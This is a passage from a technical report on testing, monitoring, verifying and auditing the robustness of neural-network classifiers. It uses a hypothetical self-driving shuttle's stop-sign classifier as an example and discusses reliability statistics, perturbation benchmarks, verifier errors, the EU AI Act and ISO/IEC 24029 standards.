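In all of these conditions, every class score stayed within 0.05 of its value on the idle computer, so a test of accuracy or stability would not have revealed a problem. The average delay also doesn't reliably show whether outputs are late. At a load of 25%, it was a third of the limit, yet more than 1% of the outputs were late. On the graphics processor, the average delay stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds throughout.

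Swami concludes that a device should have to pass a stability test and a timing test under the same load. The comparison between the processors is less clear because they also ran different software with different numerical precision, and only the graphics processor's times included preparing the image. The main finding, that delays can grow while the outputs stay the same, does not depend on this comparison, but the results come from one network on one model of computer.

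The shuttle travels less than a metre during a delay of 165 milliseconds. A backlog of images would be more dangerous. At 30 images a second and 104 milliseconds per image, the computer finishes about 38 of the 120 images that arrive in four seconds. If it processes them in order, the newest image then waits more than eight seconds. The software must therefore discard old images. A watchdog timer, which Zoppi and colleagues include among their designs, can withhold a late label so that the usual fallback applies.

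### How much operation without failure is enough?

A fault tree gives a prediction, which the operator will want to confirm on the road. By the same calculation as for tests before release, 95% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 independent approaches without a failure, or 300 days at 100 a day. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,400. Confirming the operator's target of 1 in 100,000 would take one shuttle more than eight years, though the approaches could be divided among ten identical shuttles if they ran in representative conditions. The freight train's target is impractical to confirm this way because it would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years for one train.

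Calling a record failure-free also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If the shuttle rolls past a stop sign at an empty junction, there may be no complaint and no damage. If the operator detects only half of all failures, a clean record needs to be twice as long, or about 59,900 approaches. Counting failures at the system level helps because it is usually easier to find out later whether the shuttle stopped at a junction than to find the correct class of every image.

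Evidence from before release can shorten the wait. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of the pfd, and updates it as results come in. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, so Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% sure that the pfd is no more than 1 in 100,000". The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

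Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the pfd is at most *a*, and let *b* be the limit the system must meet, with *a* smaller than *b*. The worst case places the whole probability θ exactly at *a*, and the rest just above *b*, where the system is unacceptable but still likely to pass many tests. After *n* approaches without failure, the confidence that the pfd meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − *a*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

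With *a* at 1 in 100,000, *b* at 1 in 10,000 and θ at 80%, this reaches 95% after about 17,300 approaches, or 173 days. If θ is 90%, about 8,300 approaches are enough. If θ is 50%, it takes about 32,700, more than the calculation without a prior requires. The two calculations can differ because the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief that the limit holds, while the earlier 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time.

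The assessor still has to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on the whole development process, including the choice of data, the training and formal proofs of robustness. They don't give a rule for turning evidence such as a set of proven radii into "80% sure", and in the example, raising θ from 80% to 90% halves the amount of operation required.

Both calculations also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same and that the demands are independent. An update breaks the first assumption. If the shuttle's team installs a retrained network every 90 days, each version completes only 9,000 approaches. Completing them all without a failure supports a limit of 1 in 3,000. The team can't simply add the records of different versions, because retraining can introduce new errors while removing old ones. Researchers have extended the conservative method to a pfd that changes,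 which may allow the team to count part of the old evidence.

Changed conditions have a similar effect, because the shuttle's pfd, like the classifier's error rate, depends on how often fog occurs. A record of 300 days that starts in March ends before January, so it includes hardly any of the worst weather. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for every argument based on past use.

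Treating images as independent demands would be the most serious mistake. The camera records 29,956 images in less than 17 minutes, but they could all show the same few signs. The usual formula for clustered samples gives the number of independent images that a group of *m* images is worth when their errors have correlation ρ:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, the 180 images from one approach count as about 1.1 independent images. Separate approaches are much less alike, and Zhao and colleagues report a belief that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they add that this needs further study. The shuttle may be a difficult case because it passes the same signs every day, and thousands of failure-free approaches to well-kept signs reveal little about a new sign.

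Zhao and colleagues would let an operator run the system under restrictions until the record is long enough, and would relax the restrictions as confidence grows. The shuttle might begin at 10 km/h with an attendant on board. But each relaxation changes the system that produced the record, because a higher speed leaves less time to brake and removing the attendant removes a fallback.

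## Which perturbations should count, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Any safety calculation for the shuttle needs to know how often the classifier fails, and the measured answer depends on which disturbances the testers chose. Many published tests let each brightness value change by up to 8 of 255 steps, but ordinary weather changes an image far more. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel with grey:

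foggy value = *t* × clear value + (1 − *t*) × grey

Here *t* is the share of light from the scene that still reaches the camera. With *t* at 0.7 and the grey at 0.8, a black pixel brightens from 0 to 0.24, or by 61 steps. A limit of 8 steps excludes this image. A limit of 61 steps includes it, along with an enormous number of patterns that no weather produces. The fog itself varies in only one number, so the team could instead test each image at closely spaced values of *t*. (Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so even this model is a simplification.)

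### What pixel limits miss

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds of disturbance on two networks that sort German traffic signs into 43 classes. One network was first trained on general photographs and reached 99.0% accuracy on unaltered images. The other was trained only on traffic signs and reached 97.4%. An image counted as robust if the tests found no change within the stated range that made the network misclassify it.

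Both networks withstood Gaussian noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness on at least 93.9% of images. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, the less accurate network was robust on about half the images and the more accurate one on almost none. A buyer who saw only the pixel test would choose the less accurate network, although both cope well with several disturbances that a camera on the road is more likely to encounter. Part of the difference may come from image size, because the more accurate network takes 87 times as many input numbers and small harmful changes add up across them.

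The simple tests were also too lenient in some cases. Both networks failed much more often when some parts of the image could brighten while others darkened, as happens with shadows and reflections. Their robustness to a single sticker on the sign was very low.

Combined disturbances caused further failures. In one test, 94.7% of images withstood a shift in position and 93.0% withstood a change in scale, but only 85.5% withstood both together. At least 87.7% must have withstood both changes when they were applied separately, so at least 2.2% failed only when they were combined. Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with few resources and expect carmakers' networks to do better. Even so, testing the shuttle separately for rain and glare could miss failures that occur only when both are present.

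Whether a change is realistic depends on what the image contains. Rotating a cropped picture of a sign makes sense because real signs tilt. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) uses whole road scenes and rejects rotation and shear because they do not correspond to realistic driving. It starts from a long list of perturbations in the literature and removes those that produce invalid driving images or take too long to compute in tests of a complete driving system. Removing the slow ones is practical, but the disturbances they simulate are not necessarily rare on the road.

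The mix of perturbations on the list also affects the average. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) warns that including related perturbations distorts it, because a network that withstands one of them tends to withstand the others. Suppose the shuttle's classifier is right on 95% of images under each of three kinds of noise and on 55% under glare. Its average accuracy is 85%, but would be 75% if the list included only one kind of noise.

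The same study removes perturbations that hardly affect an ordinary network. That helps in research on making networks more robust, but a safety claim should also include the tests that a classifier passes easily. For example, *nn-dependability-kit* (2018) reports that a traffic-sign network was almost unaffected by haze and fog but vulnerable to snow. An operator in a foggy area would want both results recorded.

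### Starting from what can go wrong

Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Robustness assessment and improvement of a neural network*, start from faults that the sensor can plausibly have. Their network estimates the oxygen pressure of blood from its fluorescence, so it outputs a number instead of a class, but the method also suits classifiers. For each fault, such as a clock that runs late, engineers set a range of plausible levels from *L* to *U*, a probability *p*(*x*) for each level *x*, and a tolerance between 0 and 1 for the error at that level. The robustness is then

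∫ tolerance(*x*) · *p*(*x*) d*x*, from *L* to *U*

In the blood sensor, the tolerance falls to zero once the average error exceeds 10%, a limit that medical experts considered safe.

Suppose the shuttle's team considers rain of 0 to 10 mm an hour, and the classifier meets its accuracy limit up to 6 mm. If every level is equally likely, and the tolerance is 1 where the classifier meets the limit and 0 elsewhere, its robustness is 60%. If the probability instead falls in a straight line to zero at 10 mm, its robustness is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The team can check the assumed probabilities against local weather records, but it cannot check a limit of 8 brightness steps this way.

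Some relevant changes, such as a change in the colour of the vehicle ahead, have no natural level. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests these semantic changes, which alter features that a person could name. It starts with a requirement in words, for instance that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane. A generative model then edits photographs for which the system meets the requirement, changing one feature that should not matter. A second model answers questions about the images that caused failures to identify their common features, and the next round of edits concentrates on those.

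In the driving example, changing only the colour of the vehicle ahead caused failures, and blue, green and teal did so consistently. The search found teal even though it was not on the original list of colours. In another test, adding a dust storm to images from Mars rovers made a network miss large rocks.

These tests rely on the edit preserving the requirement's conditions. If the generative model repaints the vehicle and also moves it 15 metres away, accelerating may be correct, and the test will record a false failure. A search for failures also doesn't measure how often they occur, because the software is designed to keep testing features that have already caused failures.

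### How large may a change be?

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) treats an image as the result of its true class, factors that someone can manipulate, and all other causes. It proposes that a valid perturbation changes only the manipulable factors. In an image of a sign, for example, changing the lighting is valid, but removing the sign is not. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) reports that clear formal definitions are lacking outside research on attacks, which relies on limiting the size of pixel changes.

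A size limit alone cannot separate the two cases. Suppose a distant stop sign covers 6 by 6 pixels of a colour image, and in mist each of its colour values differs from the background by 0.15. Replacing the sign with background changes 108 values and has an L2 size of √(108 × 0.15²), or 1.56. Shifting every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by a barely visible 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74. An L2 limit that allows this shift therefore also allows erasing the sign.

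In that case, a classifier passes the test if it still outputs "stop sign" after the sign has gone, and fails if it correctly changes its label. Training a network to pass such a test could teach it to ignore the sign.

The distance between classes sets an upper bound on the perturbation limit. If two images of different classes are a distance *D* apart, any limit above *D*/2 makes their perturbation sets overlap, and no classifier can classify every image in both sets correctly. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, a perturbation can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust for more than one class.

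Below that bound, the team needs a reason for the limit it chooses. For electronic noise, it can photograph the same scene repeatedly and measure how much the pixel values vary. For weather, it can take a physical limit, such as 5 mm of rain an hour, from the operational design domain. For vandalism, it could limit the size and number of stickers.

People can also check the altered images by labelling them. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) cites evidence that humans easily handle noise and blur that make networks fail, even networks that otherwise match human performance. If people can still read the sign, an error counts against the classifier. If they no longer agree on the class, the shuttle should raise an alarm instead of relying on a label.

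### The live image has no clean version

Laboratory testers add a known disturbance to a clean image, but in service the image is already disturbed and nobody has the clean version. Suppose fog has reduced *t* to 0.7 and a live test adds the same amount again. The tested image then has a *t* of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which may be denser fog than the shuttle's design allows. The label that the test uses as its reference may also be wrong already, as it was for the stickered sign, in which case the test measures how stable the wrong label is.

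Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that treat instability as a warning. The monitors compress the live image, make random changes to the network, or check whether the label holds within a radius set during training. All of them rely on the assumption that outputs for valid inputs withstand small changes. They therefore miss wrong labels that are stable, and they raise false alarms when a correct label is fragile, as happens with the radius checks.

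The runtime proofs described earlier do not require a clean version of the image if the disturbance is no larger than the proven radius. They still assume a known limit on the disturbance and a correct label for the clean image. The radii that Liu and colleagues typically proved for photographs are far too small to cover light fog, which changes some pixels by 61 steps.

The system could also try to restore the image and classify the result. This assumes that the restoration recovers the original scene and does not invent a plausible one. An attacker may also defeat the restoration. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that using diffusion models to remove adversarial changes failed when researchers calculated the attack correctly through all the restoration steps.

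A second camera or a recording from a clear day could serve as the reference instead. The second camera helps only if fog or another condition does not affect both cameras, and the recording helps only if the scene has not changed since.

The team could also measure the fog instead of restoring the image. A visibility sensor would estimate *t*, and the team would look up the classifier's error rate at that fog density, measured before release by adding artificial fog to clean images. This rate is an average over images with that much fog, so it does not establish whether the current label is right. It also applies only if artificial fog affects the classifier in the same way as real fog.

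### Certificates, attacks and sensor faults in one study

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) compares certificates, worst-case attacks and realistic sensor faults on classifiers for brain signals. The classifiers use electrical signals from the scalp to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. For each of nine people, Bindra trained the classifiers on one recording session and tested them on another.

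EEGNet is a small neural network with 2,484 adjustable weights. The other two classifiers, CSP+LDA and FBCSP+LDA, are established methods without a neural network. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Here it took 40 steps from each of two starting points. The table gives average accuracies, calculated from the published losses. Guessing would give 25%.

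| Largest permitted change | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.1% | 37.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Bindra also calculated an upper limit *L* on how fast EEGNet's outputs can change, by multiplying the limits for its individual layers. The basic check passes if a change of size ε in the input moves the outputs by no more than *L*ε. EEGNet passed for all nine people at every size tested, even where the attack reduced accuracy to 3%.

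The check had to pass because the inequality holds for any valid *L*. Like probabilistic Lipschitzness, the inequality concerns only the scores and can hold even where the label changes.

A useful certificate must compare how far the outputs can move with the correct class's lead. Bindra counted an example as certified only if this lead exceeded about √2 · *L*ε, the most by which the difference between two outputs can change. No example met this condition at any perturbation size above zero. Bindra's description of certificates passing while accuracy collapses applies only to the check on output movement. The certificate for labels gave no false assurance, because its limit was too loose to certify any example. Bindra acknowledges that the limit is conservative and suggests calculating tighter ones around each input.

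The next table gives some of the results for EEGNet under simulated sensor faults, without an attacker.

| Fault and severity setting | Accuracy | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the high-beta frequency band, 0.50 | 27.6% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.50 | 28.5% | 69.3% |
| Lost channels, 0.50 | 30.7% | 64.7% |
| Lost channels, 0.10 | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.10 | 56.8% | 16.2% |
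| Shift in time, 32 | 57.7% | 12.5% |

Several of these faults reduced accuracy more than the attack of size 0.25 did. Fault severity and attack size are on different scales, so this does not show that faults are as damaging as attacks in general. Bindra also added the faults after the usual signal processing. In a real device, noise enters before this processing, and the filters may remove some of it or spread it.

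The last row also shows that stability can differ from accuracy. The time shift changed one label in eight, but accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points. About 41% of the labels were wrong before the shift, and many of the changes must have replaced one wrong label with another or with the right one.

### Attack suites age

Even with a well-chosen perturbation set, the tools can give wrong results. An attack may find no adversarial example only because its search was poor. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and some defences make this direction misleading without removing the adversarial examples. This effect, called gradient masking, makes a network look more robust than it is.

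In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed suite, AutoAttack, and tested it on more than 50 defended networks. As Talluri recounts, they measured lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack then became a standard, but a later attack by Guo and colleagues was stronger on 16 of 20 defended networks. If an image counts as robust only when every attack fails, adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. A score from 2020 is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, which later attacks may lower even if the network hasn't changed.

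Averaging over attacks also hides how vulnerable a network is to the most effective one. Suppose a network withstands each of four attacks on 60% of images and a fifth on 10%. The average is 50%, but an attacker who can choose the method succeeds on at least 90% of images. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing even where average accuracy had improved.

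### Verifiers make mistakes too

A verifier's proof holds for every attack within the stated limit, including future ones, but only if the verifier is correct. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of tests that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Rounding is another source of error, because verifiers calculate with a finite number of digits.

Such errors are hard to find because most test cases have no known answer. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, take a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of rounding. They also count a case as robust if no verifier finds a valid counterexample and the verifiers instead claim robustness or run out of time. Neither rule can reveal an error that most verifiers share.

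Their own framework, VeriStress-GT, constructs networks whose robustness follows from their design. One construction uses pairs of units that receive the same number *s* but add different constants to it:

max(*s* + 0.1, 0) − max(*s* − 0.1, 0)

This difference is never negative, whatever *s* is. So if the score for the correct class is a positive constant plus the average of many such differences, and every other score is zero, no change to the input can alter the label. A verifier may still fail to prove this if its bounds ignore the link between the two terms, as in the earlier example of *u* − *u*. For *s* between −1 and 1, its lower bound on the difference is −0.9.

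Troxell and colleagues built 225 robust cases with nine constructions and gave five leading verifiers up to ten minutes for each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported a label change | Reached no answer | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

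They attribute many of the eight wrong reports mainly to rounding, for instance when the permitted change was 99.9% of the exact robustness radius. Some of the reference answers are less certain than others. For 31 cases, a numerical solver calculated the exact radius, so the answers in the closest cases depend on its precision. For another 22, which use polynomial networks, the team searched for a label change from 50 random starting points and found none, which does not prove that none exists.

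A false report of a label change would make the shuttle stop unnecessarily, whereas a false proof of robustness could let a dangerous label through. Troxell and colleagues found an error of the second kind in one popular verifier when they tested cases that were certainly not robust. To prove that a label is safe, a verifier must rule out a change to each of the other classes, but a preliminary step in this program appeared to report only the result for the last class it checked. If an input's label could change from "stop sign" to "yield" but not to the last class, the program could declare the input robust. The developers have since corrected the error. It could not have affected the shuttle's two-class network, which has only one other class to rule out, but it could have affected a network with 43 kinds of sign.

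The team also studied why some cases are hard to verify. One measure, for networks built from units like those in the formula above, is the share of units that may switch between zero and a positive output within the permitted region. When the result was sensitive to only a few inputs, this share had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. An operator could use such measures to judge whether a timeout points to a weakness in the verifier or to a small safety margin, but the measures cannot replace the missing proof.

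### When can two figures be compared?

Two suppliers could report 99% and 82% robustness to noise for the same stop-sign classifier if they scored it differently. Suppose each noisy copy of an image has an independent 1% chance of changing the label. On average, 99% of copies keep the label. If an image passes only when all 20 of its copies keep the label, the pass rate is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

As with robust accuracy, a supplier can raise the figure by leaving out images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation, or by testing only in good weather.

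Two figures are therefore comparable only if the perturbation, its severity, the data, the metric and the rule for passing all match. Severity is the hardest to match across different perturbations, because "level 3" fog is not necessarily as severe as "level 3" blur. Testers could choose levels that reduce a reference network's accuracy by the same amount, but the scale would then depend on that network's weaknesses.

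Even with matching tests, a comparison covers only the conditions tested. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* describes robustness as a relative rather than absolute measure of performance. The operator could ask both suppliers for the result on each image and each altered copy instead of a total. It could then recalculate both scores under the same rule, but would still need new tests for any severity that one supplier left out.

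## What do laws, standards and auditors require during operation?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require suppliers of many classifiers to make them robust and to keep checking them after the sale. As of October 2026, the robustness duty does not yet apply to any system, and the standards that should explain how to meet it are late. Following a standard is voluntary. Some older laws, such as those on medical devices, already impose duties on products in use.

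### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's robustness requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Suppliers may achieve this through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, so the Act allows for robustness at the level of the whole system. The article also calls for measures against attacks and names adversarial examples.

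*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that these provisions contain no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. If noise leaves 99% of a classifier's labels unchanged, its supplier cannot tell from the article whether 99% is appropriate. The maximum fine for getting it wrong is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026).

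Article 72 requires the supplier to set up and document a monitoring system for the period after release. The system must be proportionate to the risks and must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime. These data, some of which may come from the operator, must allow the supplier to judge whether the product still meets the Act's requirements. For a classifier, that judgement depends on an error rate, and the article does not specify how to estimate one without labels. A supplier could track alarms or confidence scores, but both can stay the same while the error rate rises.

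The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

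- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list also contains safety components for managing road traffic and for supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU product-safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

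The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The postponed chapter also contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice the monitoring duty also starts on the new dates.

The shuttle's classifier probably falls under neither date, because road vehicles, trains and aircraft have their own approval laws. The AI Act does not impose Article 15 on these vehicles directly, but it requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. But a classifier that helps control the traffic lights at the shuttle's junction could fall under the 2027 date.

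The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether many built-in systems count as high-risk. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera classifier that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but one that only sends lifts to the busiest floor would not, because its purpose is efficient service. Since the supplier determines the intended purpose, the robustness duty can depend on how the supplier describes the product.

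### Medical devices in service

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on the performance and safety of each device throughout its lifetime. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. For devices in the two highest classes, the manufacturer must update a safety report at least once a year.

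The manufacturer must also report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if a patient died or their health seriously and unexpectedly deteriorated, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents as well.

These deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the incident, which can be long after the classifier's error. If a classifier misses a small tumour on a scan, the error may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms a year later. Incident reports can therefore reveal severe failures, but they are a late and incomplete measure of the error rate.

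A medical classifier will eventually have to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Where a product law such as medical device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, the amendment by the European Parliament and Council allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's overlapping duties.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series contributes

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that surveys assessment methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on formal methods, which prove properties such as a robustness radius. Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft when ISO/IEC closed voting on 28 April 2026.

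The European standards bodies have adopted part 1, as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023) records. Tamponi and colleagues therefore describe it as a harmonised standard, but adoption alone doesn't give it that legal status. A harmonised standard is written in response to a request from the Commission. Its main legal effect begins when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, after which a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Part 1 is also a technical report that only describes methods, so it contains little for a supplier to comply with.

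The draft of part 3 is more demanding and covers the whole life of a system. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Besides the checks at deployment and during operation described earlier, the ISO/IEC draft contains the following:

| Stage | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document the robustness objectives and metrics | Describe the type, variability and intensity of expected disturbances |
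| Design and development | Describe the data, and set new thresholds if new risks appear | |
| Verification and validation | Compare each part of the domain with its threshold, and test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of the test data independent of the training data |
| Continued learning | Test the updated network on both the new and the previous data distribution | |
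| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original validation, and document how the network and its domain have changed | Use data that represent the domain at that time |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment, which can help the designers of a replacement |

The requirement on continued learning addresses a failure that a test on recent data would miss. If the shuttle's network kept learning from winter images, it could get better at recognising signs in snow but worse at recognising them in summer.

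For most of its methods, the draft requires the organisation to choose a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the context and known good practice. It gives no numbers for these thresholds. It also sets no sample size for the data collected in service, although a small sample may contain no errors even when the failure rate is too high.

The draft's suggestion to treat low entropy in a network's outputs as a sign of robustness is also doubtful. An overconfident network could have low entropy without being robust, just as it could have high softmax confidence.

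### Should one standard serve every use?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that no general standard can settle which disturbances, metrics and thresholds to use. For each use, an assessor has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. A video filter for children should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it blocks some harmless ones. The user of a shoplifting detector may prefer to catch most thieves and accept false alerts. The same loss of accuracy under noise could therefore be acceptable or dangerous, depending on which errors increase.

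They identify the data and the model, as well as the use, as reasons for choosing different tests. Blur and fog are suitable tests for images, but text needs tests with typing errors or substituted words. A small data set may favour a simpler kind of model, which has different weaknesses from a neural network.

The main example compares two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of attack, most of them at several strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images as well. Both teams measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the attack or the switch to American images. Neither result could replace the other,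 because resistance to attacks is a poor guide to performance in another population.

The tests differed, but this does not show that the networks' uses required different tests. Each team chose what to study, and a hospital might need both kinds of evidence for either network. The kidney-cancer network was also tested on images from a new source, since it was trained on an American collection and tested on images from Aachen. The proposed remedy may also be insufficient, because both networks belong to the same field and a standard for medical imaging could still be too general to specify whether to test for attacks or population changes.

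The proposed remedy combines general standards, which would define shared terms and principles, with standards for each field, which would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible countermeasures. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Suppliers could propose new methods there and describe their experience, but these contributions would only be informative until the standards bodies adopted them. This restriction matters because suppliers have an interest in promoting tests that their own products pass. The repository would also list suitable regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

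Supporters of common rules want to avoid a separate standard for every use. The Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended a few requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. It expected these common requirements to be clear enough for suppliers to select suitable tests. Fewer documents are easier to write and maintain, and speed is a serious concern because part 3 of the 24029 series was still a draft five years after part 1 appeared. Common rules also make it easier for buyers to compare products and for suppliers to sell in several sectors.

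Tamponi and colleagues think standards can hardly be both general and specific enough to guide tests. They cite the Commission's formal request for AI Act standards, in which it asks for at least a range of technical options that suppliers can choose from according to a system's purpose, with guidance on applying them. The Commission also allows for specifications for particular fields.

The two sides disagree more about test settings than about procedure. A common standard can require every supplier to name the disturbances, justify the threshold and document the data, even if it can't specify how much rain a shuttle must tolerate. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards bodies set common requirements for supporting a robustness claim, but let the methods and thresholds vary between uses as long as suppliers justify them. Judging whether the justification is good enough is then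 largely an auditor's job.

### What an audit would ask of a claim

A test measures how a system behaves under particular conditions, and an audit assesses whether the test results support a stated claim. To find out what robustness audits should cover, Owotogbe and colleagues searched for research published between January 2019 and February 2026. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They then invited 1,720 people to rate each requirement on a five-point scale, and 128 gave usable answers.

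Respondents agreed in about 81% of their ratings, and the least popular requirement had 72% support. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not adequately cover models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the team added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. It would require an audit to identify these components, examine how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state which ones the auditor could not inspect.

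The high level of agreement is weak evidence that the list is right. At least four in five respondents had no more than three years' experience of assessing robustness, and over half were aged 18 to 24. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check the quality of its data. Nobody has yet tested whether audits based on the list find more failures than other audits do.

The list is still useful for finding gaps in a claim. It asks for the boundary of the system, the disturbances, the kinds of failure, the conditions of use, the assumptions and the reasons for any exclusions. A robustness claim also needs a criterion for passing. The shuttle claim suggested earlier, with its limit of one missed sign in 200 images, gives the conditions and the pass mark, but an auditor would still ask for several additions:

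- whether the claim covers damage to the camera as well as errors by the classifier
- whether a separate limit applies to false alarms
- why the claim leaves out stickers on signs
- how the team checked that its human labels were correct

The auditor's access to the network also limits what they can conclude. An auditor who can only submit images and read the labels can estimate how often noise changes the labels, but checking a proof about the network also requires its weights. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that the audit report state any such restrictions and what they prevent the auditor from concluding.

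They treat a positive conclusion as valid only while the conditions behind it last. They would repeat the assessment on a fixed schedule and after important events, such as retraining, a robustness failure or the discovery of a new attack. Each new assessment should identify which earlier conclusions the change affects. For example, if the shuttle's team replaces the camera, it has to repeat the tests with glare and rain, but the brake tests remain valid. If it retrains the network, the old proofs and error rates no longer apply to the version in service.

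Between assessments, the operator should monitor the system and keep enough records to reconstruct a failure, including the inputs, outputs, alerts, settings and model version. Someone should check an automatic alert before treating it as evidence that robustness has declined, because an automatic oracle can raise an alarm after accuracy has recovered, as happened in Guerriero's simulation with handwritten digits.

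One respondent warned against repeating the assessment after every minor change, and Owotogbe and colleagues accept that only changes that could materially affect the claim should trigger a new one. They do not define how large such a change must be. The shuttle's team could use its separate results for clear weather and fog to calculate in advance how much fog would push the failure rate above the tolerated level, and reassess the classifier after any month with more fog than that.
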